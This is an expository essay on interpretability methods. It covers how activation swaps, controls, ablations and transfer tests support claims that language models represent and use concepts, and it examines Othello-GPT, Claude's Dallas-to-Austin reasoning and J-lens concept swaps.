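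In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer draws on a cue that influenced the answer. The cue, a sentence attributing a wrong option to an expert, made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. In one model, editing along a direction fitted to the cue affected the explanation more than editing along a random direction with matched geometry, in all three runs. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Someone who had used only the random control would have reported a success. Eftekharizadeh adds that a failed control means only that the claim is "not established", since the model may use the cue by a route that the experiment didn't test.

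An untrained network is another useful control. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that had to say whether a price lay within a given range. They repeated the search on a network of the same size with random weights. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the site, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. The learned subspaces scored 0% on a second random network. A trained model that can't do the task is a stricter control, since its states are more like those of a competent model. One example is the small Pythia models that Sutter and colleagues aligned with an algorithm the models had never learned.

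How much should a control's score reduce our confidence? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{use}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{no use}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{use})}{P(\text{no use})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{use})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{no use})}$$

Suppose that before the experiment, we think it equally likely that the model uses the concept and that it doesn't. A swap would succeed 90% of the time if it does and, based on the control, we estimate 80% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so a success raises the probability that the model uses the concept from 50% to only about 53%. If the control rate had been 10%, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%.

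Multiplying the ratios from hundreds of swaps can overstate the evidence. For 90 successes in 100, the product is $1.125^{90} \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 39, but this treats every swap as an independent test. All 100 use the same learned direction, so if training found a shortcut, it would work repeatedly. The calculation also assumes that an unused concept would score exactly 80%. If controls on similar tasks score anywhere from 70% to 92%, a score of 90% is unremarkable however many pairs it covers. Training the control several times, on several tasks, would show how much its score varies.

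### Transfer without retraining

If a direction represents a concept, it should also work in cases the training pairs didn't cover. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this transfer among the requirements for showing that a direction represents a concept and isn't just a way to control the model's behavior. The other requirements include specificity and a proper fit with the model's other computations.

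Wu and colleagues trained a swap in Alpaca for "the price is above the lower limit" on the range from \$5.49 to \$8.49, then applied it unchanged to the range from \$2.51 to \$5.51. The best IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. For an algorithm that checks both limits, the best IIA fell from 86% to 83% when they put irrelevant text before the question. It fell by the same amount when they changed the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". The subspaces from the untrained network scored 0% on all these checks. So the successful swaps in Alpaca do more than make the word "Yes" more likely, though they could still depend partly on a general preference for affirmative answers.

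Making the model do something different with the swapped value is a stronger test than trying new prompts of the same kind. Even the parasite features of Sutter and colleagues passed the test with new prompts.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned models to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then edited the internal record of one state without changing the written text. If the model computes from that record, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When the next move was different, the outcome changed to match.

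Another swap used a state from a run where something different happened next. In the first version of the task, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the other run's continuation 20% of the time. So the model mostly treated the copied numbers as a state to apply the current move to, rather than as a ready-made answer. This is strong evidence of control over a specific variable. It also makes it more plausible that the model naturally uses that variable, because it applied its normal operation to the edited value. But these models were explicitly trained to write out the states, and other models may not store them as cleanly.

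Steering produced similar outputs in a different way. A vector built by averaging attention-head outputs gave the desired next state on 64% of new examples in the first version, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. In two ordinary language tasks, the steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change between prompts, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that size.

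Transfer can also show that a label is too broad. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained subspace swaps to control which colour the model reports. Swaps trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, also worked on others, such as beliefs and memories. They flipped 79% to 92% of answers on average in three models, compared with 28% to 38% for random subspaces of the same size. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the edit was at layer 34 of 36, so some of the transfer could come from a shared late step that outputs one of two colours.

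Steele and colleagues then added a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a swap trained on the reported colour always changed the report and never changed who got the object. A swap trained on the recipient always changed the recipient, and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. Calling the first swap's direction "the object's colour" would be misleading, because the model doesn't apply the rule to it. The two swaps were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the swap for the report also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

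Successful transfer mainly supports the identity claim, because each new context where the swap works rules out some rival labels. If the swap fails to transfer, that only narrows the claim, since a model may handle gender separately in different constructions and use a real gender direction in each.

### Removing the state

Holding a state constant on ordinary inputs directly tests whether the model normally uses it. If pronouns then stop matching their subjects, researchers should also check that the model's other predictions survive and that fixing random directions doesn't cause the same errors. Even then, the result wouldn't establish that the state represents the concept itself, since fixing a direction also removes anything else encoded along it.

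The model may use the state even if the pronouns still match after the swap. Mueller (2024) explains why in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, starting with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If just one of them hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so testing one throw at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

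An effect is overdetermined when several causes are present and each would be enough to produce it alone. This can happen in a network when a later unit saturates. Let $B = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, with $A_1 = A_2 = 1$. Removing either input leaves $B$ at 1, while removing both takes it to 0. Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect of its own. He still recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as removing them where they are active, because redundant causes can show up in the first test but not the second.

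His other problem is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a state may strongly affect a component that affects the answer, while also triggering something that cancels the effect.

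Mueller shows what researchers can miss, using the example of Pythia-70M continuing numbered lists. An earlier study kept only features that affected the final prediction. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not where that feature got its input. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome and found features for particular numbers in the first layer, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The model uses these to compute the layer 3 feature, even though tests on the final prediction had missed them. Whether that counts as natural use depends on which outcome is being studied. For example, a state whose effects on a pronoun always cancel carries no net influence of gender to the pronoun, but it may still be part of how the model processes gender.

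### Failed swaps

A swap can also fail because the researcher edited too little or in the wrong place. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Swaps at one position didn't transfer the task. For one pair of tasks, swapping the states at all the example positions transferred the task 96% of the time at layer 8, but only 15% of the time at layer 4 and 10% at layer 16.

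The carry in addition is a harder case. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained Boundless DAS to swap the carry in two versions of a model. Although the learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, swapping them gave the predicted answer for only one of the 64 test pairs in one version and eight in the other. The swaps did little better on the pairs used for tuning, so poor generalisation alone doesn't explain the result. The result counts against a linear carry variable at the chosen layer and position, but not against other encodings or other sites. Wu and colleagues add that failing to find causal structure with their method doesn't prove its absence, since researchers can test only the algorithms they think of.

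### When later components compensate

Removing a component can change what later ones do. The best-known example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads called name movers normally write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

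Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. To find such backups, they measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, it requires already knowing the main components, and removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

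Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving about 30% visible.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that some apparent compensation is a gradual response to the change rather than a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They moved the signal in these neurons gradually from its normal value to the opposite one (a full swap) and measured how later components responded. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then jump, but 68 of the 81 later directions they tested responded roughly in proportion to the change.

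Of these 68, 52 opposed the neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. The opposition already existed in the unedited model, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition, which looked like repair. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach behaved the same way, all of them opposing the signal.

The meaning of an ablation result depends on how other components respond to the one removed. Suppose a component adds 5 to a logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 2. If a dormant backup supplied the missing 3 after the removal, the component was responsible for the full 5 in the unedited run. If a later component had always subtracted 3 in response to it, its net contribution was 2, as the ablation measured.

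Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing opposition alone explains self-repair. This may go too far, because they chose the 81 directions for the words that these promote or suppress, and the proportional response holds only up to a full swap. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds that as the first ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M are removed one by one, backup heads contribute more and existing suppression also fades almost to nothing. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence against natural use until someone has checked how the later components respond.

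### Weights that read the direction

A direction can affect the output only if a later component reads it, and researchers can look for such components in the weights without running the model. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine between the direction the main neurons write and the direction the component reads, then compared it with the cosines for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Better-aligned components responded more strongly to the interventions, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

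The cosine is a useful cross-check because its calculation uses no edited states. However, it doesn't predict whether a component will oppose or reinforce the signal. It also covers only direct connections, so a low cosine can't rule out a route through intermediate layers. A high cosine doesn't establish that the model naturally uses a pathway, because the weights of a dormant pathway can also produce one.

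In the two-dimensional king and queen example, the later layers give both coordinates similar weights, although only the first coordinate differs between the unedited runs. From the weights alone, we might infer that both coordinates matter. Even with both the weights and the unedited states, we can't determine whether the first coordinate represents gender or something correlated with it.

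## Three published concept swaps examined

In three well-known experiments, researchers changed a concept inside a network and the output changed to match. The first network predicts moves in the board game Othello. The other two are language models, one answering questions about Dallas and the other about spiders. None of these edits is strictly an activation swap, because none copies a state unchanged from one run into another. The new values came from a probe in the Othello work, from rescaled features in the Dallas work, and from the edited state itself in the spider work. How much we can conclude from each experiment depends mostly on the evidence the researchers collected besides the edit.

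### A board inferred from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Earlier moves affect which moves are legal only by changing the board, and a list of those moves determines the current board without showing it.

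In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters, to continue lists of Othello moves with legal moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that the model was never given the rules or shown a board. It still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that it did so even in unfamiliar branches of the game, so it hadn't just memorised games.

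Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square's contents from the model's activations. Non-linear probes did well, but linear ones did badly. When they changed the activations to correspond to a different board, the predicted moves changed too. They concluded only that the internal board can be used to control the network's behaviour "in certain situations".

This can be a demanding test. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on c4, white discs on d4 and e4, and nothing on f4. Black can play f4, which traps both white discs. If an edit turns e4 black in the model's internal board, f4 is no longer legal along this row, because no white disc is next to it. If the edit turns d4 black instead, f4 stays legal, because d4 and f4 would still trap e4. An edit that only made f4 less likely would fail the second case.

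The non-linear probes turned out to be unnecessary. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, Nanda and colleagues discovered in 2023 that the network doesn't record discs as black or white. It records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let $m$ be +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

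$$\text{the disc is black exactly when } m \times t = 1$$

No linear function of $m$ and $t$ can separate black from white, so a linear probe for "black" fails even if the network stores $m$ along a single direction. A simple linear edit to $m$ was enough to change the predicted moves. The first team's edits also worked, even though the team had described a real representation with the wrong variable.

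The Othello-GPT probes were trained to predict the board from the model's states, not to make edits succeed. This removes the main worry about learned swaps, which is that their training rewards any edit that produces the right output. The results are therefore good evidence for the information and control claims. They are also fairly good evidence for the identity claim, because changing one square has specific consequences for the moves around it.

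Showing that a model naturally uses a concept is harder. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports earlier work in which a linear board representation appeared even in a network with one layer and one attention head. But Hazineh and colleagues found that a shallow network can encode the board without using it.

Researchers also disagree about what the network has learned. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes it as a "hidden internal model of the game rules and board state". On a rival view, the network is a large collection of local rules. One neuron might respond to "own disc on d4, opponent's on e4, nothing on f4" by making f4 more likely, and many others might work similarly.

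This conflict is smaller than it seems. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for neurons that follow particular rules, but it also describes a two-step procedure in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The neuron just described reads three squares of the board, so it fits the second step. The definition of a legal move in Othello amounts to a list of local patterns, since a move is legal if it traps a line in at least one of eight directions.

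The disagreement matters more for the first step. A network might have a general way of working out which discs change colour, or it might use separate shortcuts for different squares, inferring that d4 is white from a few particular earlier moves and handling e4 in some unrelated way. The edits can't show which method it uses, because they overwrite the contents of d4 however the network arrived at them.

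The most useful further experiment would examine the network's mistakes in unedited games. Researchers could find positions where the probe reads the wrong colour for a square, then check every predicted move that depends on that square. If the network naturally uses the encoded board, its illegal moves should be ones that would be legal on the board the probe reads. If all the dependent moves are wrong together, they probably share one record of the square. If some are still right, the network has separate rules that don't use that record. A well-trained network makes few mistakes, but a version from partway through training would make more.

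### From Texas to California

The second case concerns a question that seems to need two steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It may have first worked out that the state was Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

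Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, which approximates Claude but has parts that are easier to interpret. It replaces the neurons in Claude's MLP layers with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. The replacement model doesn't explain attention. For each prompt, it copies Claude's attention patterns and adds "error nodes" that make up the difference between its activations and Claude's.

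Lindsey and colleagues then drew a graph of how the features active on the Dallas prompt affected each other and the answer, and grouped related features by hand. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". They conclude that the model does real two-step reasoning but also uses a shortcut that doesn't go through Texas.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the concept of Texas when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features stayed mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. For the swap, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in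 place of "Dallas" to find features for California. They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

To inhibit a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value. If a Texas feature has a value of 3 and the multiplier is −2, the edit sets the feature to −6, whereas removing it would mean setting it to 0. Features of this kind are normally zero or positive, so the edit suppresses Texas more strongly than any prompt could and may create a state that the model never reaches on its own. In some swaps, the new features had to be activated more strongly than in others, and in these the replacement wasn't a U.S. state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

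They are frank about other limits:

- Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.
- Even in those examples, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
- The editing method holds features before a chosen layer at their edited values, so some agreement with the graph is guaranteed there. After that layer, the graph may show indirect effects that don't exist in Claude.

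For the last reason, they treat the change in Claude's actual answer as the most important check. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the edits' effects, so they couldn't choose labels to suit the results.

The swap supports the control claim for this prompt. The natural-use claim also has some support, because the graph describes an unedited run and the results of the inhibition experiments matched its main predictions. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the influence of "Dallas" goes through Texas rather than the shortcut. A strong enough push towards California could produce "Sacramento" even if Claude normally relied mostly on the shortcut.

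A question about capitals doesn't fully establish whether the features represent the state itself or something narrower that only helps to choose a capital. One could test this by asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent the state, swapping Texas for California should change the answer from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

A more important experiment would repeat the original swap at natural strength, giving the Texas and California features exactly the values they have in the Oakland run. Researchers would compare the result with that of copying the whole state from that run at the same layers and positions. Suppose the whole-state swap moves the logit difference between "Sacramento" and "Austin" by 8. If the features alone move it by 6, they account for most of the whole-state swap's effect. If they move it by only 1, the published result depended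 on the extra strength.

Outside researchers can't open Claude 3.5 Haiku to try this. They have, however, run similar two-step swaps on open models, using a newer technique.

### From a spider to an ant

Anthropic published that technique, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026. It released a summary, *A global workspace in language models*, and a long paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper compares part of the model's states to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in people. One can judge the swaps without deciding whether that comparison is right.

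For each layer, the J-lens averages over a thousand ordinary prompts how a small change in the state would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving a state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more disposed to say "spider" at some point. A swap exchanges the amounts of two such directions:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \;\longrightarrow\; h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

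The columns of $V$ are the directions for the two words. Multiplying the state $h$ by $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each direction in $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. For example, let the directions be (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant". The state (5.6, 0.8, 3) contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant". After the exchange it contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", which gives (4, 4, 3). The last number stands for everything outside the two directions and doesn't change, so most of the state still comes from a sentence about a spider.

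The main example uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the expected new answer ranked first in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

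Nobody trained these directions on the test questions, but the J-lens chooses directions by their effect on the model's words, so a swap might push the answer directly. For example, the "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

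An arithmetic prompt gives even better evidence. To answer "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Sonnet 4.5 goes through the intermediate values 21 and 42 before reaching 49. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number produced different answers depending on what it replaced, so later layers must have calculated with it.

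Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap works for several questions. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The results for other concepts were worse:

| Concepts swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

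Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction. This pattern is partly built into the method, because exchanging the two amounts hardly changes a state that contains little of either direction. It is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that the model relies on these directions when they are active.

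#### What the swap leaves unchanged

The most informative experiment used passages in Spanish. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the model's activations, the model identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages, and the J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task.

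"The language of the passage" is therefore too broad a label for what the swap changes. The model uses this direction to answer questions about the passage's language, but uses some other mechanism to continue the text. Neither direct questions alone nor a probe would have revealed this.

For natural use, Gurnee and colleagues went beyond swaps. They built a separate probe for the intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions and split it in two. One part was a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, and explained only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped along each part:

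| What the swap exchanges | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens directions | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their unedited values | 6% |

Most of the information about the concept therefore lies outside the J-lens part, but it affects the answer mainly through that part. This result still comes from edited runs, and removal gives more direct evidence of what the model relies on. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to say next, sharply reduced accuracy on two-step questions. Doing so over the widest range of layers reduced it almost to zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. This shows that the model relies on the set of directions, but not that it relies on "spider" in particular.

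One experiment removed a single concept. A sentence implied a country such as France without naming it, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier relevant layers made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, while removing another country's direction had a much smaller effect. With the "France" direction removed, the model could still name France when asked which country the sentence described, so it seems to need the direction in those layers to avoid naming France but not to name it.

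The control claim is therefore well supported for countries but much less so for the other categories. The evidence for natural use is stronger than in the Dallas case, but it is limited to particular tasks. The arithmetic and Spanish results help support the identity claim because they show both what the swapped value does and where it has no effect.

#### Open models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the work with two students on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He describes the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Swaps worked in a multilingual task and had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda thinks experimenter error or a weaker model could be the reason.

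The two-step questions gave the most interesting result. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, because pairs such as France and Paris may be linearly related. Suppose the output direction for "Paris" is $f + k$ and the one for "Beijing" is $c + k$, where $f$ stands for France, $c$ for China and $k$ for being a capital. If a swap adds $c - f$ to the state and this reaches the output unchanged, the logit of "Beijing" rises relative to that of "Paris" by

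$$(c - f)\cdot(c - f) = \|c - f\|^2$$

This is always positive, so the swap favours Beijing even if the model never looks up a capital. Nanda doesn't think this explains the results in Claude, where, in the relevant layers, swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer. He is persuaded that models have some shared store of intermediate results.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extended the swaps to concepts that take several tokens, such as "black hole". They derived directions for these concepts in five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and swapping the directions shifted answers towards the replacement concept. They take this as evidence that the representations participate in the model's later computation, which is a stronger claim than that changing them can control the answers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026)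 applies country swaps to models that also read images, and it states its conclusion more carefully. If the answer changes from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", that shows only that changing the country representation "can influence" how the model computes the capital.

*iLens* (2026) reuses the prompts released with the J-lens and requires both words in a swap to have the same capitalisation and spacing, so that the swap doesn't also change those. In its tests of intermediate concepts, it keeps only questions that the unedited model answers correctly. This makes success easy to define but gives no information about the model's mistakes.

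The most useful experiment here would use an answer that has no prior relation to the concept. A prompt could assign arbitrary codes, such as 7 for France and 4 for China, and then ask for the code of the country that makes champagne. Nothing in the model's training links France to 7, so the linear shortcut isn't available. The edit should cover only the words of the question, because editing the list too would exchange the countries there and leave 7 as the correct answer. If the swap changes the answer from 7 to 4, later layers must have used the new country to look up its code. If the swap works in Claude but fails in Qwen, the replication found a real difference between the models, not just questions that were too easy.
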